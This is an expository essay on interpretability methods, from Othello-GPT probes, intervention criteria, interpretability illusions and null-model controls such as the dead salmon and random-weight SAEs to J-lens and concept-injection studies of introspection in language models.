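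Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and very similar features across the models. This makes it much less likely that the original result was specific to one network. But the similarity does not show how much each model relies on these features, especially late in the game.

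### Yetman's argument from interventions

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* uses the Othello experiments to argue that language models sometimes do more than look up stored patterns, which some critics deny. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state helps cause that behaviour. Probes test the first two conditions and interventions test the other two.

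Othello-GPT seems to meet all four, and a plain look-up table could not have handled the missing opening. A critic might reply that the network contains a fuzzier table, which groups similar inputs and gives each group a similar answer. Yetman answers that the groups would then represent features of the input. He may be too quick, since a table that groups games by their last three moves would not represent the board. Still, if the network contained only such a table, it would be hard to explain how changing its internal state for one square made it produce legal moves for a position that cannot occur.

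He doesn't think good behaviour alone is enough to show that a system uses an internal representation. A driver who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route may have a mental map, or she may have taken every right turn until she got there. An intervention can separate these explanations, because altering the map should send her to the wrong place only if she was using it.

Yetman considers two problems with interpreting interventions. The first is that an edit may have no effect because the system has a second, sufficient cause of the same behaviour, as when lightning strikes a house that is already on fire. He replies that researchers can run a network repeatedly on the same input and disable each cause in turn, and that finding a backup is itself part of the explanation. This is much harder in monkeys, so the failure to change their fine judgements of depth is weaker evidence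 than a similar failure in a network would be. The second problem is that one state may carry several contents, in which case an edit changes them all. To address this, he adopts Harding's proposal to check that probes for other properties give the same results after the edit. He adds that every science that infers causes from interventions faces these difficulties, including research that stimulates human brains with magnets. That is true, but it won't reassure someone who also doubts the conclusions of those sciences.

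The word "robust" is the weakest part of the argument. An electric doorbell carries information about visitors, the current in its wire makes it ring, and it works in any weather. If this counts as robust, the doorbell meets Yetman's conditions and the wire represents visitors. Yetman admits that how robust a behaviour is depends on the task and the environment, and that there is no universal limit, so whoever applies his test has to decide how varied the conditions must be. He also leaves open what language models represent, but his conditions concern a particular feature, and "mine" and "black" will meet them equally well in any test on a single turn.

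### A pathway that is normally dormant

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how even a successful edit can mislead researchers. An edit along some direction may change the output exactly as predicted, but through a pathway that the network does not ordinarily use.

A network with three units, A, B and C, is enough to show the problem. For every ordinary input, A and C equal the input and B is 0. The output is 2B + C, so A does not affect it.

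| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with A + B set to 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with A and B both copied from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction A + B holds the input, and finds that it predicts the input perfectly. She then runs the network on input 1 and raises A + B from 1 to 5, leaving C and the difference between A and B unchanged. The output becomes 5, as she predicted. The direction passes both tests because it combines A, which carries the input but doesn't affect the output, with B, which affects the output but is the same for every input. The last row of the table shows that copying both units in full has no effect, even though it is a bigger change than copying their sum.

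This complicates both Yetman's and Harding's conditions, since different parts of a supposed vehicle can satisfy different conditions. It also affects causal abstraction, because a search for the direction that best controls the output may find one like A + B. Makelov and his colleagues reported examples in real language models, including one in a task where the model must identify which of two people received an object.

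Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and Icard, argued in an early 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the examples in language models resulted from how Makelov and his colleagues had trained and tested their edits. The three-unit network suggests why the dispute is hard to settle. B is dormant if we treat single units as the network's parts. But the output depends only on the quantity 2B + C, which always equals the input and is never dormant. Someone who takes that quantity as the vehicle could say that the edit changed the right thing in an odd way.

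Researchers can guard against the problem without settling this dispute. They can compare the effect of editing a direction with the effect of copying all the units it involves, as in the last row. They can edit only the part of the direction that later layers use, and see whether the effect remains. They can also check whether the edited activations resemble those from ordinary inputs, since no input gives the values 3, 2 and 1. This last check complicates the Othello results. Positions that no game can reach are a demanding test of whether the network follows the rules, but their activations are bound to be unusual too. It therefore helps that Nanda and colleagues traced one of their directions to its source using the network's weights, without any edit. The direction for "A4 is empty" points almost exactly opposite to what the first layer adds to the activations when A4 appears in the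 list of moves.

### Edits in larger models

An edit to a general language model is harder to score, because no one can list the legal next words in a conversation. Yetman discusses a 2024 study in which Adly Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. One item was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. When they raised an item for brain science, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

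These edits leave little doubt that the items affect what the model writes. But an item could represent either the Golden Gate Bridge or an instruction to mention it, and both could explain why the model starts talking about the bridge. Researchers could help distinguish the two by testing whether the item also affects answers that depend on the bridge without naming it, such as the quickest way to drive north from San Francisco.

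Suppose a researcher copies an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without the reasoning, and the model then gives the right answer. The copied state might contain the answer itself, a partial result or something that selects a method. Copying the state into a run on a different question could help distinguish these possibilities, because a stored answer would be wrong there, while a method might still work.

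### Two players at one board

Two people sit on opposite sides of an Othello board, and each names the squares from their own side. The square one calls A4 is H5 to the other. The starting position and the rules look the same from both sides. The network receives only numbers from 1 to 60, so each person could use their own names for its inputs, internal states and outputs, and both would correctly predict the result of every edit.

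They would have much less freedom to disagree about what the network does. If one of them claimed that it ignores the colours of discs, or that the squares next to a move never matter, a single edit could show that the claim was false. Their choice of vehicle would also affect the result, since an electrode in the wrong place has no effect on a monkey's reports, and the vector for one square cannot replace the vector for another. Some choice would remain, because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues changed the same predictions by different methods, and both had to decide how many layers to edit.

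Edits do least to settle what to call these states. They can rule out names that imply the wrong rules, since describing the states as a chess position would not let anyone predict the network's moves. But someone could describe them as a grid of two-coloured lamps that switch according to the rules of Othello, and no change to the activations would be evidence against that description. We say "discs" because of where the lists of moves came from. Even that is not quite decisive, because a computer generated the 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, without anyone placing a disc on a board.

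## Tests on systems where the right answer is known

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board non-linearly, but they had no known answer to check this against. People who study brains and trained networks are nearly always in this position, so a misleading method can go unnoticed for a long time. Some researchers have therefore tested their methods on systems where they already knew what there was to find, or that there was nothing to find.

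### Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. They alternated ten seconds of photographs with twelve seconds of rest and looked for voxels that were more active during the photographs.

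A scan of a dead salmon found 16 active voxels among 8,064, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. A voxel counted as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand tests, so 8,064 tests should produce about 8 false alarms from noise alone. Neighbouring voxels also tend to share the same noise, so false alarms often form clusters that look like a brain region.

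Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported as active, and the other limits the chance of even one false alarm anywhere in the scan. No active voxels remained with either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. This is probably because, by the arithmetic above, noise should produce about 8 active voxels and the scan shows 16, so around half of them are probably false, which is well over 25%.

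All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In a later journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% of the relevant studies had corrected for multiple tests, compared with only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session.

Whether the salmon was thinking about people's emotions did not depend on how anyone analyzed the scan. The first analysis was simply wrong.

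### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

The opposite test uses a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. They simulated only the start of each game, with no one playing.

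**Lesions.** Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do once that area is damaged. Jonas and Kording forced each of the chip's transistors in turn to stay on permanently and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and just one game for 186. It made no difference for the rest. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, that the chip uses for whatever program it is running, so it would be wrong to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

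Disabling one of these transistors stopped Donkey Kong but left the other two games working. It would be wrong to conclude that the transistor is *for* Donkey Kong, because that implies other games can do without it, and Jonas and Kording think this is unlikely to hold for games they did not test.

**Tuning.** Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spiking rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong preferences, much like neurons in the visual cortex. But none of the five they present in detail is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The preferences probably arise because both the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness differ between stages of the video game the chip was running.

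Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the group as a whole was far more coordinated than independent transistors would be. Recordings from neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

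Some of the other results were correct but not very informative. One method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Two followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but this does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

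Jonas and Kording acknowledge differences that could make a chip an unfair test of methods designed for brains. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, brains do much more in parallel, and evolution does not work like a team of engineers. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and fewer modules, and an experimenter can change anything in the simulation.

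However, Jonas and Kording also say that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than the chip, which makes the lesion test less fair. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, and the games differ in their programs, not in the transistors, so the chip is a poor place to look for parts devoted to one game. A brain area that deals mainly with faces might be easier to identify by damaging it. The same may be true of a trained network, because training stores what the network has learned in its weights. Jonas and Kording also think that lesions would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The study shows that results can look just like published neuroscience without explaining how a system works, but it does not show that lesions are useless for studying brains.

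The right answers about the chip do not depend on which voltage we call 1, because the enthusiasts worked from photographs of the wiring and their simulation runs the same way under either convention.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder. To test whether such features show what a model has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

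Suppose a layer has 4,000 units. With the settings that Heap and colleagues mostly used, a sparse autoencoder for this layer has a list of 64 × 4,000 = 256,000 items, each a direction in the space of activations. For each token, it picks 32 items and adds them together in different amounts to rebuild the layer's 4,000 activations. Training adjusts the list until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Researchers don't specify what the items should mean, but they hope the items will correspond to separate concepts, because any piece of text involves only a few of the many concepts that a model can represent.

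There are far too many items for people to name, so researchers have another language model read passages in which an item was active and write a short explanation of what the item responds to. To score the explanation, the researchers mark words in a set of passages. The item was active on the marked words in only some of these passages. A language model given the marked passages and the explanation then predicts which ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

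Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, sampling 100 items from each autoencoder. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors a model starts with for each token. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token appeared.

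For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the items reflect anything the model learned. Similarly, a probe's accuracy on parts of speech could be high even in untrained layers.

One item from a completely random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That explanation is bad, but the item reliably detects "Stark". Other items in random networks responded to single words such as "trainers" or "papers".

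Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks contain such items. The first is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a token's vector is 2u + 3v, where u and v are directions from a long list. If a layer multiplies every vector by the same random matrix W, the result is 2Wu + 3Wv. The directions have changed, but the vector still combines two items in the same amounts. The second possible reason is that random networks add to this structure or even create it. Networks also apply non-linear functions, and when Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, the results were easier to rebuild from a few items than the original vectors were. They leave open which reason matters more in transformers.

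Earlier studies were more encouraging. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores did distinguish trained from random networks, but their models had only one layer. Their result fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, because an unusual word is rare in text and has its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

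They also measured how many different tokens each item responds to. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models items mostly responded to only one or a few. The control's items also responded to many tokens, but nobody could explain what those tokens had in common, so this measure is useful only alongside the explanation score. Only the trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and also had good explanations.

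The salmon's active voxels would probably have been elsewhere in a second scan, but the "Stark" item should respond to "Stark" in new text too, because the random network does keep that token distinct from others. The mistake would be to claim that the network had learned to do this, or that it does anything useful with the result.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested two common ways of explaining a network. They used networks so small that they could list possible explanations and check them all. One network had two inputs, two layers of three units and an output. Its task was exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

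The first way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues tried removing every possible combination of units and connections. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on every test input. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each unit in these circuits. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has the value 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If any value above 0 counts as "true", the unit computes "or". If only 2 counts as "true", it computes "and".

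An interpretation also had to fit the other units in the circuit, which ruled out many of these readings. Each circuit still had 536 complete interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. This total excludes interpretations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, and any that assign a gate to several units together, as a direction such as A minus B would.

The second way is to begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Exclusive or can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could follow. They tested only two of the 56 on this network and found both. In total, 159 mappings of one formula or the other onto the network's units passed every interchange test, in which a researcher copies the values of some units from the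 network's run on one input into its run on another.

As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

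Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out either. They leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that works is enough to predict or control a network, but understanding how it really works requires stricter criteria, for example that an explanation must account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. They add that uniqueness may be impossible, as in classical mechanics, where two different formulations make the same predictions. Large language models might not have this problem, but Méloux and colleagues think someone would have to show why.

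Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. Each of the 85 circuits would compute exclusive or if the rest of the network were removed. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is how the intact network computes it.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (first posted December 2025) proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. An opinion poll estimates how people will vote from a limited sample, and a good one reports its margin of error. Similarly, a researcher estimates how a network works from a limited number of inputs and interventions, and the result might be due to chance or a poor choice of method.

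The researcher first states three things, which are the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and how to measure a wrong answer. The questions might be what the network would output after various changes to its units. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives)

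Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. People choose the questions, and the network then determines how well each explanation answers them. The paper acknowledges that a researcher could choose questions that favour a particular explanation, so it requires researchers to report their choices.

Researchers should also run the same method on random networks. If a score on the trained network is real evidence of learning, few random networks should match it. The test is

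p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on versions of BERT with random weights in any layer. Presumably words like "wonderful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

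A third experiment looked at the locations of places, which Gurnee and Tegmark had read from a language model's activations. In a small Pythia model, a probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude using the embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The probe did better with trained layers than with random ones, and the difference was clear by the last few layers, so the model had learned something about location beyond what was in its embeddings. This comparison is much better evidence of a learned world model than the probe's accuracy alone.

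Random networks are a good check for errors, but we can't use them to choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. The paper illustrates this with a system that has one input and two internal units, A and B. Each unit copies the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we remove either unit, the output is still correct, so the remaining unit seems to be the mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are identical.

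We can settle this by intervening on A and B. Suppose the input is 0 and we set A to 1. The output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only B matters. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only A matters. The only explanation left is that the system uses both.

Errors like the salmon's active voxels are, if anything, evidence against observer dependence, because an analysis can be wrong about a brain only if there is a fact for it to get wrong. Several explanations that fit equally well would be better evidence for observer dependence, but only if no possible experiment could tell them apart. A and B did not meet that condition. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 does meet it, and so does describing two units by their sum and difference instead of their separate values, but neither changes any prediction about what the system will do.

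The thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found are harder to classify. Their circuits only had to give the right outputs after the rest of the network was removed, so further interventions on the intact network might eliminate many of them. The 159 mappings are a more serious problem because they had already passed interchange tests, although those tests did not require a mapping to account for every unit. It is easy to see which intervention will separate rival explanations of a two-unit network, but nobody knows this in advance for a large language model, so several explanations may keep fitting equally well only because no one has found the right experiment.

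## Whether a system can read its own internal states

In every experiment so far, people outside the system decided what its states meant. But if a representation needs a reader, that reader could be another part of the same system. Baker and colleagues allow for this, since on their account the user of a representation can be a later brain area or network layer.

The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* applies this idea to brains. A sudden bright light triggers a blink reflex, and the rest of the brain doesn't need the information. The essay calls such activity a mere signal. Retinal cells that detect edges do more, because they make information available to the thalamus and then to a series of cortical areas, each of which extracts more from it. On this view, activity represents something when other subsystems can use the information it carries.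 That would answer Brette's complaint that neural codes are often codes only for the experimenter, provided that some part of the brain uses the code.

The essay adds that these subsystems are sensitive to the meaning of a firing pattern rather than its exact details. A neuron can't respond to meaning directly, but many slightly different patterns can have the same effect on the next area, as slightly different voltages do on a logic gate. So Lerchner's mapmaker isn't needed to decide which patterns count as the same.

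### The regress

We can't explain how you recognise a face by saying that one part of your brain looks at the pattern in your visual cortex and understands that it means "face", because we would then have to explain how that part understands anything. If it did so by means of its own internal state, that state would need a reader too, and so on without end. Philosophers call this imagined reader a homunculus, or little man, and any explanation that relies on one has the same problem.

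The regress stops if the reader doesn't have to understand what it reads. A later unit can just add up its inputs and respond to the total. But the hammer of an electric doorbell also just responds to current, and Ramsey would ask what we gain by calling the current a representation. The reply therefore works only if the reader is simple enough to need no reader of its own, and if saying what the system's states stand for helps us explain the system better.

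A state that many different mechanisms read might meet this requirement. Suppose changing one state in a language model changes its answers about a country's capital, language and continent, and the new answers are all correct for one other country. Each answer may depend on a simple mechanism, but if we described the mechanisms one by one, their agreement would look like a coincidence. Only one mechanism reads a doorbell's wire, so there is no such agreement to explain.

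### Finding the states a model can put into words

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small shared workspace whose contents they can all use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first searched for states that the model was ready to put into words.

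For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one token would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

Averaging matters because a state might lead to a particular word in one text for reasons specific to that text. A model has a fixed table of weights that turns its final layer into a score for every token. Combining J with this table gives one direction per token in each earlier layer. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B. If raising A by 1 raises the score for "soccer" by 2 on average, and raising B by 1 lowers that score by 1, then the direction for "soccer" is 2A − B. When A is 3 and B is 1, the layer's score along this direction is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

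Gurnee and colleagues call this method the J-lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of rates of change. The J-space contains the activations that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, and its contents were meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

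### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these states by measuring how far the activations lay along two of the directions, then swapping the two amounts and leaving everything else unchanged. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

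The Golden Gate Bridge item lacked this kind of test. If the state were only an instruction to say "ant", swapping it in would not have changed the number of legs in the answer. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number, and that the swap doesn't work just because the "ant" direction contains some "6".

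They also tested whether different computations can use the same internal state. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the prompt was about the capital, the language or the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active in the J-space before the swap, perhaps because the model represents them in some other way.

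Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space is special or just one of many places where a swap would work. They built representations of the unspoken steps by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing, without using the J-lens. They then divided each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but stopped it from altering the relevant J-space contents, the success rate fell to 6%.

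Some tasks bypass the J-space even when the relevant information is there. In one example, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
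| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the J-lens detected the language about equally often in all four tasks, but only the first two tasks depended on it. A probe could have found the same information in all four and missed this difference. Similarly, the model could break lines of text at the right length without putting the character count in the J-space. When someone asked for the count, it appeared there, and swapping it changed the answer.

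The J-lens finds states that affect which words come next, so some link between those states and the model's reports is built into the method. This objection applies less to the results for unspoken steps. The method can name a state only with a single token, and it doesn't show how several active concepts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some of its results, and they describe the number of directions allowed in the J-space as somewhat arbitrary.

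### Planting a thought and asking about it

A model might use an internal state without being able to report it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a known state to a model's activations. To make a state for "lightning", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was asked about lightning and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that only some trials would contain an injected thought, and asked what it detected.

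In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey found that models can sometimes notice and identify an injected concept. An online summary of the paper gives a success rate of about 20% of trials for the strongest model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms.

In one version of the experiment, Gurnee and colleagues injected J-lens directions while Sonnet 4.5 was processing the instructions. The model reported the injected concept in 54% of trials. When the concept was lightning, it did not write about lightning elsewhere in its reply, so the injection had not simply made it more likely to say the word. The reporting rate fell to 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) most specialised in relaying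 J-space contents. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

A wrong answer can also have an internal cause. When Gurnee and colleagues made the model begin its reply by falsely claiming that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens showed that "elephant" had already been active while the model read the instructions.

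*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to say what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This suggests that noticing a change and identifying it are separate abilities, and that researchers can learn much about content only from the model's ability to identify the change.

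### Four criteria and a proposed mechanism

Lindsey sets four criteria for counting a report as introspective:

- Accuracy: the report describes the internal state correctly.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on that state, so changing the state would change the report.
- Internality: the influence stays inside the model. A model that notices it has been writing about lightning for no reason, and infers that someone has interfered, fails this test.
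- Metacognitive representation: the report comes from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task around these criteria. They gave a model a list of ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which position had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not get clues from its own earlier output. The results with positions labelled 0 to 9 in order were:

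| Model | Right position, concept injected (%) | Any position, nothing injected (%) | Right position, random direction injected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The false-alarm rates in the middle column come from only 30 prompts per model, and they depend heavily on the labels. With the digits shuffled, LLaMA reported a change in 26 of 30 trials that had none. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the success rates are weak evidence about an average concept.

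The researchers traced the model's reports to two groups of attention heads. The 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position it names. They set the gate heads to the values they take when the injection is at one position, and the router heads to the values they take when it is at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the model report far fewer changes, even when the router heads still encoded a position.

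Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, since the injected state does not lead directly to a position label. The evidence seems weak, because a device that we can explain entirely in terms of switches could regulate its reports in much the same way. For example, a burglar alarm that checks its own wiring might have one relay that turns on a fault display and another that selects the number of the faulty sensor. Cutting power to the first relay would blank the display even if the second had selected the right number.

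### Accurate reports without self-representation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires privileged access, meaning that the model cannot get the answer from its input alone. The report must also come from a representation of another internal state as an internal state. They compare this to a program that can use the values in its memory and also obtain descriptions of them.

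Some experiments fail to establish even privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well or better using only the vectors for the input words, so success at this task need not reflect knowledge of the model's own activations. When they instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

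Injection experiments pass this test, because the text is the same with or without an injection. But in these experiments, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the Claude models in Lindsey's study, which might do better.

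Zou and colleagues' experiment complicates this criticism. Random directions as large as the injected concepts produced no more reports than no injection at all, so these models were not detecting just any disturbance. Both studies' results would make sense if models detect out-of-place concepts, whether these come from an injection or a strange prompt. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation across both.

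Higher accuracy would not settle whether a model can read its own internal states. Singh and colleagues cite a model that researchers had trained to detect injections, which succeeded in 95.5% of trials without a false alarm. If an injection increased the overall size of the activations, and any size above a simple threshold made the model write "my activations were altered", the report could be very reliable without the model needing to represent its activations. Singh and colleagues explicitly connect this problem to Ramsey's.

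Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of stronger evidence. First, a state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to other relevant abnormalities, not just to one kind of injection. Second, the model should use the state as information about its own processing, for example by becoming more cautious about its answers. Third, researchers should check whether the state tracks its supposed meaning or only a cue that triggers it. If the cue might be large activations, they can test large activations without an injection, and injections that leave the overall size of the activations unchanged. Singh and colleagues accept that even this evidence would not be conclusive, and that a model could pass their three-way test without representing its own states.

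The J-space contains some candidates for these tests. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-lens showed "orange", but also "thinking" and "focused". The last two words might describe what the model was doing or just echo the instruction to concentrate. Removing them and checking whether the model could still keep "orange" active would help distinguish these possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether J-space contents represent other internal states or are only more accessible representations of the world.

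### Whether this removes the outside interpreter

The internal-reader reply does not depend on whether language models can introspect, because later layers of a model read some of its states either way. For example, a later layer can use the state for "spider" to work out the number of legs without representing that it is doing so.

Because of those readers, several things are not up to the researcher. The claim that the model needs the J-space state for "Spanish" to continue a Spanish passage is false, whatever the researcher calls the state. The researcher did not choose the name "spider" either, because the J-lens takes its names from the model's list of tokens. The researcher still has some freedom in saying what a state represents. After the swap from France to China, any name for the new state has to fit the answers about the capital, language and continent. That rules out "Japan",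 unless someone also renames all the capitals, languages and continents to match, as the two Othello players could rename every square. With more readers, a consistent renaming has to change more names, but it is still possible.

Self-report adds less than one might expect to the evidence about what a model's internal state represents, because someone still has to interpret the words in the report. In an injection experiment, the researcher uses a word such as "lightning" to create a state, injects that state into the model, and compares the word with the model's answer. The two words would still match if we gave both a new meaning. However, the researcher controls neither what "lightning" means in English nor whether the model says "lightning" or "apple". A report can therefore expose a mistaken label, but only if there is separate evidence that the report depends on the state being labeled.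 Injection can provide that evidence, but simply asking a model what it is thinking cannot.
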